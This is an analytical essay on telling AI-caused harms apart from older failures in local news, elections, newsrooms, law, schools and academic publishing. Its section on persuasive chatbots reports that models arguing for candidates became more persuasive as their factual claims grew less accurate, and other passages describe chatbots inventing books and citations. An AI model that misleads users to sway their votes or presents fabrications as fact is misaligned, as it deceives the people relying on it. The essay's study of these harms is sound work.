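American newspapers were closing long before chatbots could answer their readers' questions. *The State of Local News 2025* (Medill, 2025), a count by Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that almost 40 per cent of local newspapers have disappeared since 2005. The Courier-Herald gives the totals as nearly 3,500 papers closed and 5,428 remaining. Fortune (2025) reports lower figures, a fall from 7,325 to 4,490, probably because it leaves out daily papers.

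Fortune reports that 136 newspapers closed in the year to October 2025, about 2.4 per cent of those open at the start of the year. That matches the average annual decline in the number of papers between 2005 and 2025. Poynter lists more expensive newsprint, weaker demand for advertising, and elderly owners without successors as causes, all of which predate ChatGPT. But a paper can lose money for years before it closes, so any damage from AI may take years to show up in closures.

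Newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $9.8 billion in 2022, according to the Pew Research Center's estimates. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of that period. Some of the money had gone to Craigslist, a website that cut local papers' income from classified advertisements. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 34 per cent in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2025, so 38 of the 44 points were lost before ChatGPT came out.

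### Visits to news sites since 2022

Individual publishers have reported steep losses of traffic, but the timing often makes it hard to attribute all of the loss to AI. Business Insider's visits from search engines fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21 per cent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That period starts seven months before ChatGPT's release and two years before Google gave all its American users AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results.

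The same article reports an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. SparkToro's estimate for 2020 was already about 65 per cent, though that figure was worldwide and used a slightly different definition.

Early chatbots seem to have taken few readers from news sites. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tracked the browsing of 2,041 households that adopted chatbots, using later adopters as a comparison group for earlier ones. About 20 weeks after adoption, use of traditional search engines had fallen by more than 20 per cent and smaller websites had lost visits, but visits to news sites had not changed. The data end in 2023, when most chatbots could not look up current events and so were a poor substitute for news sites.

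Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman studied news publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, a working paper finished in December 2025 and revised in April 2026. For the first version, they ran an algorithm on estimates of daily visits to 30 large newspaper sites to find dates when the average level shifted, and it found drops in April 2023, November 2023 and August 2024. They then compared the newspapers with the 100 busiest retail sites in the six months before and after each date, using a form of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to retailers whose earlier traffic had followed a similar path to the newspapers'. Only the last drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. After August 2024, the newspapers' visits fell by 13.2 per cent relative to the retailers', or by about 8 per cent in a simpler version of the comparison.

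AI is only one possible cause of that drop. Google introduced its summaries across the United States in May 2024, but in August it also changed how it ranks websites, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online marketing. Retailers are also an awkward comparison group for those months, because Christmas shopping would have raised their traffic and made the newspapers look worse, while the presidential election would have raised the newspapers' traffic.

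Zhao and Berman found no evidence that the newspapers had replaced their journalists. The editorial share of the newspapers' job advertisements held steady after November 2022 and rose in some months. However, hiring of all kinds was shrinking, and job advertisements do not record layoffs.

These publishers also didn't fill their sites with cheaply produced text. Relative to retail sites, the number of page elements that mark articles fell by 31 per cent, while interactive elements such as buttons and forms rose by 68 per cent. Zhao and Berman think publishers were moving towards formats that a chatbot can't easily copy. However, they counted elements in the pages' code, which a redesign can change without changing the journalism.

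### What it cost publishers to block AI crawlers

Publishers may have lost some readers through their own response to AI. About three-quarters of the 30 newspapers instructed at least one AI company's crawler, a program that collects web pages, not to access their sites. Zhao and Berman compared each site's traffic before and after it did so, and their estimate of the lost traffic was much smaller in the second version of their paper than in the first.

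| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of visits, SimilarWeb's traffic estimates | 23% | 7% |
| Loss of visits, Comscore's panel of households | 14% | 6% |
| What they measured | Monthly visits | Weekly visits, up to six weeks after blocking |
| Comparison group | Publishers that blocked later | Publishers that blocked later or never |

PPC Land attributes the change to the different time windows and to updated methods. If readers leave gradually, a study that follows them for months will find a larger loss than one that stops after six weeks. Changing the comparison group could also matter, because publishers that never block may differ from those that are about to start.

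Even the 7 per cent loss is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval includes zero for two of the three traffic data sources in the revised version. The first version also implied that blocking raised visits to mid-sized publishers by about 60 per cent, which is hard to believe and suggests that the method was measuring something else.

Zhao and Berman favor the explanation that a chatbot stops mentioning a publisher that blocks it, so people gradually forget the name and visit less. The dates don't fit this well, because much of the blocking happened in 2023, when, as Padilla and colleagues point out, nearly all chatbots relied on fixed training data and gave no links. A model that had already been trained on a newspaper's archive would not have stopped mentioning the paper within six weeks. Perhaps publishers blocked when they expected a bad few months for other reasons. Traffic was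 not falling before they blocked, which is evidence against an existing decline, but they could still have expected one.

### Experiments with AI summaries in search

The best evidence that AI reduces visits to websites comes from an experiment in early 2026, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the rest to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many of them dropped out or evaded the extension that their results are only suggestive.

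| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that triggered an Overview: share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38 per cent where they appeared. The last row is a check on the method because the extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups did behave almost alike there. People made about as many searches with Overviews as without, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

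Google produced an Overview for about 42 per cent of searches. If the other 58 per cent still average 0.63 clicks each, the average over all searches is 0.52 clicks with Overviews and 0.62 without, a loss of about 16 per cent. The site in the earlier example earns $20,000 a month from a million visits. Losing 16 per cent of its Google visits would cost it $1,600 a month if Google supplied half of its readers, and nothing if all its readers came directly. The harm therefore depends on both AI summaries and the older reliance on search engines.

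Google has argued that the visits it still sends are of higher quality. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through did not stay longer or leave less quickly than those who had seen no Overview. Links inside the Overviews supplied about 8 per cent of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that, in a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, people clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of their visits to an Overview.

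The experiment included only desktop Chrome users, and it covered all websites rather than news sites in particular. If Google shows Overviews less often for searches about current events, newspapers will have lost less traffic than other sites.

Research on Wikipedia shows how much such estimates can depend on the method of calculation. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. Google began testing AI Overviews in the United States in March 2024 but did not bring them to India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil until August. In a February 2026 draft, they estimated that Overviews had cut visits to the English articles by about 15 per cent.

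That draft's averages allow a rough check. Daily views of the English articles fell from 1,458 to 1,216, or 17 per cent. Those of the other editions together fell from about 153 to 133, or 14 per cent. Subtracting the second fall from the first, in views, gives a loss of about 220 a day, or 15 per cent of the English starting level. But the English articles get nearly ten times as many views, so a seasonal dip of the same percentage removes nearly ten times as many. Comparing the percentage falls instead gives a loss of only about 4 per cent.

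Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan subtracted views because a publisher's income depends on the number of visits. Their estimate stayed at about 15 per cent when they used weekly totals, and was 16 to 17 per cent when they counted from the full American launch in May.

AI answers can also increase reading if the publisher runs the search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 people who used the search box on the Washington Post's site in autumn 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer with links to Post articles above the usual results. They read 18 per cent less of the Post's articles per search but searched 29 per cent more often, so each person read about 6 per cent more overall.

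The extra searches did not happen on Google, and if they had, Google would have kept most of the benefit. Lee and colleagues warn that the effects may depend on who operates the search page. The technology loses publishers readers on one company's site and gains them a few on another's, so it is hard to describe it as simply destroying the news business or simply exposing its faults.

### Election deepfakes and the substitution test

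Nobody keeps a daily count of political lies the way analytics companies count website visits. Research on AI and elections has therefore relied heavily on collected cases, especially of deepfakes (AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened). Before 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections, many commentators predicted that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale.

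Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested that prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using a collection WIRED magazine had compiled that year. They asked whether each item was meant to deceive and, if so, what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. The second question is a substitution test, because if a cheap alternative existed, AI may only have replaced it.

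Half of the 78 items were not deceptive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders so that the government could not identify and punish them. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make similar material would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which "cheap fakes" such as mislabelled or crudely edited footage were seven times as common as AI-made items.

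In one of the best-known cases, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in January 2024 from a cloned voice of President Biden urging them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant behind it had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The call was deceptive, but a good impressionist could have recorded the same script, so by this test AI added little.

However, the test shows only whether people could have done the same thing without AI, not whether they would have. Suppose political hoaxers used to make 10 fake recordings per election at $300 each, and with AI they make 30 at $1 each. An impressionist could have made all 30, so each looks like a displaced harm when examined alone, but 20 of them would not exist without AI. Telling displaced from amplified harm requires using the same method to count similar fakes from earlier elections, and WIRED's collection covers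 only AI cases from one year.

The easier alternative to AI also has to work as well as the AI version. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video in the style of the national broadcaster's news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. Anyone could have typed the same lie for free, but faking a bulletin with the familiar faces and voices would have been far harder without AI, and these probably made it believable for some viewers. Connolly won with about 63 per cent of the vote, so the video did not change the result, but it could still have kept some of her supporters at home.

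In the same month, the Republican campaign committee for the US Senate released an advertisement for the 2026 midterms in which an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, repeated a remark about the government shutdown. Schumer had made the remark to the news outlet Punchbowl, but not on film. A printed quotation would have passed a fact-check, and AI supplied only the face and the smile. It is hard to say whether such an item belongs in a count of deceptive deepfakes, so two researchers collecting cases from the November 2026 vote could easily reach different totals.

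### Why the predicted effects did not appear in 2024

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the supply of misinformation was never the main limit on its influence, an explanation that does not depend on how many fakes there were. There was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and most people pay it little attention, so adding more changes little. Those who seek it out usually agree with it already, and they accept crude fakes as readily as polished ones.

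Simon and Altay also doubt that AI's ability to tailor messages to each voter makes much difference. Tailoring adds only a little to the effect of a good general message, and campaigns still have to get people to look at the tailored version. Experiments done long before AI found that campaign advertising and canvassing seldom change voters' minds in general elections.

This argument is stronger than the substitution test because it covers the quantity of fakes as well as their quality. If it is right, AI could multiply the number of false items without causing much more harm. It can also be tested, because if demand is the limit, AI should matter more wherever people choose to spend time with it, as they do when they ask a chatbot political questions.

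### Chatbots that persuade

Experiments on chatbots suggest that the prediction may not be reassuring. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate in an upcoming election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

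*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science the same month, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

The participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. In an election, the average effect on voters is roughly the share who have such a conversation multiplied by the shift it causes. If 2 per cent of voters talked to a partisan chatbot and each moved by 4 points, the average shift would be 0.08 points. Simon and Altay's argument about attention therefore still matters. If a fifth of voters took part, the average shift would rise to 0.8 points, although the effects of rival chatbots might cancel out.

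The substitution test gives a different result here than for deepfakes. A trained canvasser could have held any one of these conversations, but hiring enough canvassers to hold a million of them would cost a campaign millions of dollars. A review of deepfakes would also miss these conversations, because they happen in private and leave nothing for journalists to find.

### Real footage dismissed as AI

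Politicians can also dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, another possible harm that case collections leave out. In August 2024, Trump said that a photograph of a large crowd at Harris's rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although many people had filmed the crowd and reporters had seen it. The photograph was real, so a count of deepfakes would not include this episode.

Researchers call the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend". For a paper of that name in the American Political Science Review, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno told more than 15,000 Americans about real political scandals and randomly varied how the politician had responded. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video. AI-generated video has become more convincing since these experiments, so real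 video may now be less effective against such false claims.

Politicians denied true stories before AI, and in the experiments a denial could work without any mention of deepfakes. AI has amplified the harm if it has made denials more common or more believable. Repeating the video experiment now would test whether denials have become more believable.

### Estimating the cases nobody found

A collection of deepfakes contains only those that somebody recognised, so it may miss the most successful ones. It can also overcount, because journalists looking for AI may label ordinary editing as AI.

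Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have failed to see, and it could help here. Two teams collect cases independently and compare their lists. If the first has n₁ cases, the second has n₂ and m appear on both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 80 deepfakes and another finds 60, of which 40 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 120. Together the two lists contain 100 cases, leaving about 20 that neither team found.

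The method assumes that every fake is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the viral videos and miss fakes that circulate in private messages. Their lists will therefore overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. The method also counts fakes without measuring their effects, and a single recording sent to the right few hundred people could decide a local election even though a thousand unseen deepfakes might change no votes.

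### An invented summer reading list

Newsrooms have made their own mistakes with AI. On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, though the authors were real. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a new novel by Isabel Allende. The list was part of a 64-page supplement that the Philadelphia Inquirer also carried. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote the list, told 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the results.

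Several people could have caught Buscaglia's mistake. He had written much of the supplement for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and its editors did not catch it. The Sun-Times then printed the supplement without anyone in its newsroom reading it. A spokesman for the paper's owner said it had not traditionally reviewed such material because it assumed the supplier had.

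Two months earlier, a fifth of the Sun-Times's staff had taken buyouts, and many people connected the cuts to the list. The cuts may well have made the newsroom more careless, but they probably did not remove the check that would have stopped the list, since the owner said the paper had never applied that check to supplements. Its absence had done little damage while supplement writers took their books from publishers' catalogues. A tired freelancer without a chatbot might have picked dull books or copied another paper's list, but he would have had little reason to invent ten novels and write a summary of each.

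Journalists have also invented things without AI. In 2003, the New York Times found fabrication, plagiarism or other serious problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles that its reporter Jayson Blair had written in about seven months. Blair tried to deceive his editors, whereas Buscaglia seems to have believed the false output of his own software. A newspaper that guards against dishonest reporters, for example by asking about their sources, may still have no way to catch the mistake of an honest one who has not checked a book list.

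The reading list can't show how often newspapers print AI's mistakes, and for few newsroom failures do we know how many AI-assisted articles were published in total. We do for the technology site CNET, which published 77 articles written with the help of AI around the end of 2022 and later corrected 41 of them. But CNET reviewed those articles only after outsiders had found errors, and it did not check its human-written articles the same way for comparison. Some of the 41 corrections may therefore reflect closer checking rather than a higher rate of errors.

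Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran detection software on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The software classed about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at smaller local papers, which also have the fewest editors left to check what they print. The researchers measured AI use but not errors. To find out whether readers of local papers now get more false information than they used to, someone would have to check the facts in both recent articles and articles from before 2022.

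## What the distinction changes in policy and law

Legislators, courts and universities often have to respond to a harm before anyone has made that kind of comparison. If they blame AI for an old failure, they may restrict AI and leave the failure in place. Blaming the institution for harm that AI adds gives AI companies less reason to change their products and leaves people unprotected while the institution reforms itself.

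By September 2024, 19 US states had passed laws aimed specifically at AI in political campaigns, according to *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025). These laws don't cover politicians' own false claims or real footage with a misleading caption. The News Literacy Project counted seven times as many cheap fakes, which are made without AI, as AI-made items, so a ban that removed every AI-made item would leave seven-eighths of the combined total in circulation.

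If everyone treats invented references as the journals' problem, the makers of ordinary chatbots have little reason to add checks that would prevent them. Journals could catch most invented references by looking up every citation, but thousands of journals would have to start doing so, while a few developers could prevent many of them. Aaron Tay, who works in the library of Singapore Management University, explains that search tools built for academics retrieve real papers before writing an answer, then use ordinary code to confirm that each citation matches one of those papers. Tay tested 100 references from two such tools. A checking service flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. The test was small, and these tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

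### Who caused it, who pays and who can prevent it

Both mistakes are easier to make when people confuse three questions that can have different answers: who caused a harm, who is legally liable for it, and who could prevent it most cheaply.

The hypothetical journal with weak checks publishes 50 fabricated references in 10,000 papers and would have published 4 without AI. Suppose each fabricated reference costs $2,000 to investigate and correct, or $100,000 in all, and the journal sues the company whose chatbot its authors used.

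A court would normally start with the but-for test. Without the chatbot, 46 of the references would not exist, so the chatbot caused $92,000 of the loss. The company could correctly reply that the journal's weak checks caused 45 of the 50, but this doesn't disprove the journal's claim, because a loss can have several but-for causes, so shares of blame can overlap.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the same loss. In a Minnesota case from 1920, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire from a railway engine may have merged with other fires before it reached the plaintiff's property. If each fire alone would have destroyed the property, none was a but-for cause, and no one would be liable under that test. The court avoided this result by letting the jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage. The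 same problem could arise at the journal if two co-authors each pasted in an invented reference from a different company's chatbot, and either reference alone would have led the journal to retract the paper. Under the but-for test alone, neither company would have caused the retraction.

The company might also argue that a sound journal would have suffered much less. In personal injury cases, courts have long held that a defendant takes the victim as found. Someone who carelessly hits a person whose skull is unusually thin has to pay for the fracture, even if most people would only have had a bruise. But the defendant does not have to pay for damage that would have happened anyway, a limit that Canadian lawyers call the "crumbling skull" rule. The Supreme Court of Canada explained both rules in *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), where a man with a history of back trouble suffered a herniated disc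 after two car accidents. He recovered full damages because nobody had shown that the disc would have herniated without the accidents.

The two rules match the two meanings of "AI only revealed it". A thin skull is like a revealed weakness, which did little damage until something exploited it. The defendant pays for all the damage that follows. A crumbling skull is like a harm that was already happening. At the journal, the crumbling skull rule would excuse the company from paying $8,000 for the 4 references that would have appeared anyway, but not the other $92,000. But courts developed these rules for injured bodies and might not extend them to a publisher's finances.

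Unlike a person with a thin skull, a journal can be at fault for its own vulnerability. Under comparative fault, which most American states use in some form, a court reduces the award by the claimant's own share of the fault. Suppose a jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the authors, 30 per cent to the journal and 20 per cent to the company. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company owes 20 per cent of $92,000, or $18,400. AI's attributable fraction is still 92 per cent, because it depends on what would have happened without AI and not on how badly each party behaved, which is what the jury assessed.

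The journal might still lose, because a claimant in a negligence case must also show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. This journal bought nothing from the company and lost only money, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The duty requirement similarly protects publishers. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher had no duty to check the accuracy of a guide to wild mushrooms, after two people who relied on it to pick mushrooms needed liver transplants. A reader harmed by a fabricated reference would probably have as much trouble suing an American journal, even if the journal's failure to check references was a but-for cause of the harm.

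Identifying the right defendant can also be hard. The author may have used a writing app from one company, built on a second company's model and a third company's data. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that such supply chains disperse responsibility and make failures hard to trace. They distinguish stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing a harm. Not all of these depend on a finding of blame. The journal, for example, can correct a paper before anyone decides who should pay compensation.

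### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the loss fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the damage. These invented costs show how the idea applies to the journal.

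| Who acts | Cost for 10,000 papers | References prevented | Cost of preventing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, by checking citations with code | $25,000 | 46 | About $540 |
| The journal, by looking up every citation | $30,000 | 45 | About $670 |
| The authors, by looking up works they have not read | $50,000 | At most 50 | At least $1,000 |

Each fabricated reference costs $2,000, so any one of these measures would be worth taking, but the best policy here is to get only one party to act. Once the company has acted, only 4 references remain, and the journal would spend $30,000 to prevent 3 of them, or $10,000 each.

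Under Calabresi's approach, the company would pay, given these costs. If cheaper software cut the journal's cost to $20,000, or about $440 per reference, the journal would become the cheapest cost avoider. The best rule might then leave the loss with the journal, even though AI would have caused as much harm as before.

The company's figure also assumes that authors don't switch to a chatbot without the check. No single company can prevent this, because anyone can download and run some models. That is a practical reason to rely on journals even if AI caused most of the harm. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages institutions even when it works as intended, and people who accept that view have more reason to prefer strict rules for AI itself.

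### School bans and AI detectors

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, restricted AI in September 2026. New York's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from two-year-olds to eighth graders, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in supervised pilots of five tools, most of them for less than an hour a week. Some students are exempt from the rules, such as those who need AI because of a disability, and teachers may still use it to plan lessons. In Los Angeles, software blocks AI tools on the district laptops and tablets of about 378,000 students, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

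Mayor Zohran Mamdani justified the ban on the grounds that he had yet to see a study, apart from sponsored research, showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school students (Fortune, 2026). He did not rely on proven harm, so his reasoning puts the burden of proof on those who want AI in the classroom. The two-year experiment in Tennessee middle schools did find a gain, but much of it may have come from the practice platform rather than its AI tutor.

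The restrictions, though, fit the evidence badly as a remedy for lost learning. In the ALEKS logs, time spent on word problems fell much more among high-school students than among younger ones, so New York's strictest rules cover the ages with the smallest drop. The best-supported risk is that students have a chatbot do their unsupervised homework, and Los Angeles cannot stop them from using AI on their own devices unless they sign in with a district account. Both districts had other reasons to act, including parents' worries about screen time.

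Even in school, officials can't easily separate AI from other software. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) notes that Google now puts AI summaries above its search results by default, and that Los Angeles simply told students not to interact with them. Victor Lee, who worked on the surveys of high-school cheating, expects disputes over products that nobody considered when writing the rules. Supporters of bans reply that even an imperfect one can change what companies sell. Georgetown University professor Meg Leta Jones hopes that the pause will lead to safer products for schools. If it does, a restriction that barely affects homework could still reduce harm.

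It is too early for results. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) reports that the high-school pilots had not started a month into New York's moratorium. Students complained that staff were still using AI for quizzes, slideshows and posters, which the rules allow. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

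AI detectors also target the technology, but they act only after a student has handed in the work. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 43 per cent of American teachers of sixth to twelfth grade used detectors regularly. Detectors can miss much of the AI-written work and also lead to false accusations against honest students. If a detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest essays, and its mistakes are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays a year has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false accusation (1 − 0.99²⁰). At an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent.

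Many schools also use detectors without having decided how students may use AI. Only about three in ten of the school staff DeJager surveyed said their district had a formal AI policy, though the samples were not representative. A student in a district without a policy could be punished for something nobody had forbidden.

### What Stanford and Princeton changed

Stanford's honour system was failing before ChatGPT existed. According to the Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), students reported two of the 136 Honor Code violations in 2018–19 and none of the 393 in 2020–21, during the pandemic. The code relied on students to report each other and discouraged staff from watching exams, which a ban on chatbots would not have fixed.

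Universities could have acted sooner. In 2014, the economics department at Middlebury College decided to supervise its exams, according to AACRAO, an association of university registrars and admissions officers. Brian Conrad, a mathematician who worked on the change at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that ChatGPT helped persuade the student government to approve a trial of proctoring by making existing problems clearer.

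That trial began in 2024 and grew to more than 50 courses in one term. In April 2026 the Faculty Senate voted unanimously to allow proctoring across the university. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that instructors in the trial said it helped them assess learning and reduced students' frustration. These are participants' opinions and don't measure cheating. Stanford leaves the choice to instructors, so researchers could compare supervised and unsupervised sections of the same course. But the new bylaw recommends that departments treat all sections alike, which is fairer to students and makes the effect of proctoring harder to measure.

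Princeton went further by making supervision compulsory, although the change needed only one line in the faculty's rules. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) points out that the Honor Code itself had never mentioned supervision. The new proctors watch and take notes but do not interfere, and a student committee still judges each case. The proposal predicts that an extra witness will reduce false accusations as well as missed cheating. Students were less united than the faculty. In a survey of 806 students reported by Bonette, 50.1 per cent favoured proctoring and 44.9 per cent opposed it.

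Princeton's take-home finals fell from 168 to 49 before the vote on the new rule, so the rule did not cause the fall. Instructors were already replacing take-home exams, partly with exams that nobody would supervise until July 2026. They also scheduled 61 more papers, projects and presentations than a year earlier, according to a student newspaper count quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). That increase equals about half of the fall in take-home exams. A chatbot can help with a paper at least as easily as with a take-home exam, so some of the risk may have moved rather than shrunk. Proctoring exams does not prevent chatbot use on other assignments. In a 2025 survey reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, 25 per cent of seniors taking arts and science degrees and 37 per cent of those taking engineering degrees admitted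 using a chatbot on an assignment that did not allow it.

The ALEKS placement tests suggest that supervision works, but some students in the Middlebury experiment broke the rules while two supervisors were in the room.

### Limits on conference submissions

Conferences face a different problem because they can't supervise researchers as they work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

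A well-written proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, but AI has weakened that evidence. The video tests understanding more directly, and the public list makes authors risk their reputations on every submission, including those that reviewers reject. An author could still pass the video test by reciting an explanation written by a chatbot.

The rules did not keep submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for earlier meetings. There might have been even more without the rules, but nobody can tell from the total. A limit of five papers affects only the most prolific authors, so it can't stop growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each. For 2027, ICLR, the machine-learning conference, set a limit of 20 papers for any author, but only one for submissions by people who have never published at a major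 conference in the field. That could slow the growth in papers from newcomers, but it also restricts a good doctoral student with two sound results.

More submissions also don't necessarily mean worse ones. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at the leading theory conferences. If so, some of the extra submissions are good research, and the conferences need more capacity to review them as well as better ways to keep papers out.

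### ArXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output

ArXiv's penalty targets harms that arise when authors use AI carelessly. According to Tay, arXiv can ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check what a chatbot wrote. Invented references count as such evidence, and so do stray remarks by the chatbot or dummy figures that the authors forgot to swap for their own data. Once the year is over, arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy on X and discussed it with Nature.

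Authors may still use AI, and those who already check their references have nothing extra to do. The penalty therefore falls on people who carelessly let a chatbot's mistake become a false citation. The high standard of proof is also sensible, because İlter's first audit wrongly flagged hundreds of real references.

Whether the penalty deters anyone depends on how often arXiv catches offenders. If it caught one offender in five, the average penalty per offence would be about two and a half months. If it caught one in a hundred, the average would be less than four days. Before the policy, arXiv's moderators missed most invented references in submissions. Requiring peer review after the penalty is a weak safeguard, because journals also let most invented references through. A repeat of Zhao and colleagues' audit could show whether the rate of invented references on arXiv has fallen relative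 to archives without such a penalty.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments can't always wait for audits like that one. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in Science in 2025 that research on digital harms is stuck in a "failing cycle". According to the University of Cambridge's summary, technology companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. Good causal evidence then arrives too late for governments to use, so the companies face little regulation and have little reason to fund research. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research needed to produce it.

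Orben and Matias propose registries, like those for polluted rivers, where people can report harms. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof that would let scientists start testing remedies while still studying the harm. Panels of experts or affected people could set the standard, and it would be even lower for companies that obstructed research.

A registry can identify a new harm quickly, but it can't measure a trend, since reports will rise as more people hear about the registry. Testing remedies early is a better way to separate AI's effects from older failures. If a harm shrinks when researchers change the AI and keep everything else the same, AI was contributing to it. New York could have used its moratorium for such a test by starting it in randomly chosen schools. The moratorium applied to all the younger children at once, and the announcement mentions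 no comparison group for the study that will follow.

A lower standard of proof makes sense for some rules and not for others. Ignoring any benefits of research in the meantime, a rule is worth adopting if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that AI adds to the harm, H is the amount of harm the rule would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the rule. If a short pause would cost 1 unit and might prevent 10, it is worth adopting once p exceeds 10 per cent. A permanent ban that costs 8 units needs a probability above 80 per cent.

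Restrictions on speech can do serious harm. Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at the free-speech group The Future of Free Speech, argues that fear drove the laws against election deepfakes. Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result, aims that ordinary political criticism shares. Many such laws have no exception for satire. A federal judge blocked one in California, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Calvet-Bademunt adds that deepfakes had little effect on the 2024 elections, even though the EU's AI Act was not yet in force and many American states had no such laws.

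The evidence from 2024 is now old, and later experiments on persuasive chatbots suggest a risk that deepfake laws don't address. But the objection to vague criminal laws would still apply even if deepfakes became more effective, because prosecutors could use those laws against satire. That objection applies much less to a pause on classroom software or a rule that authors must check their citations.

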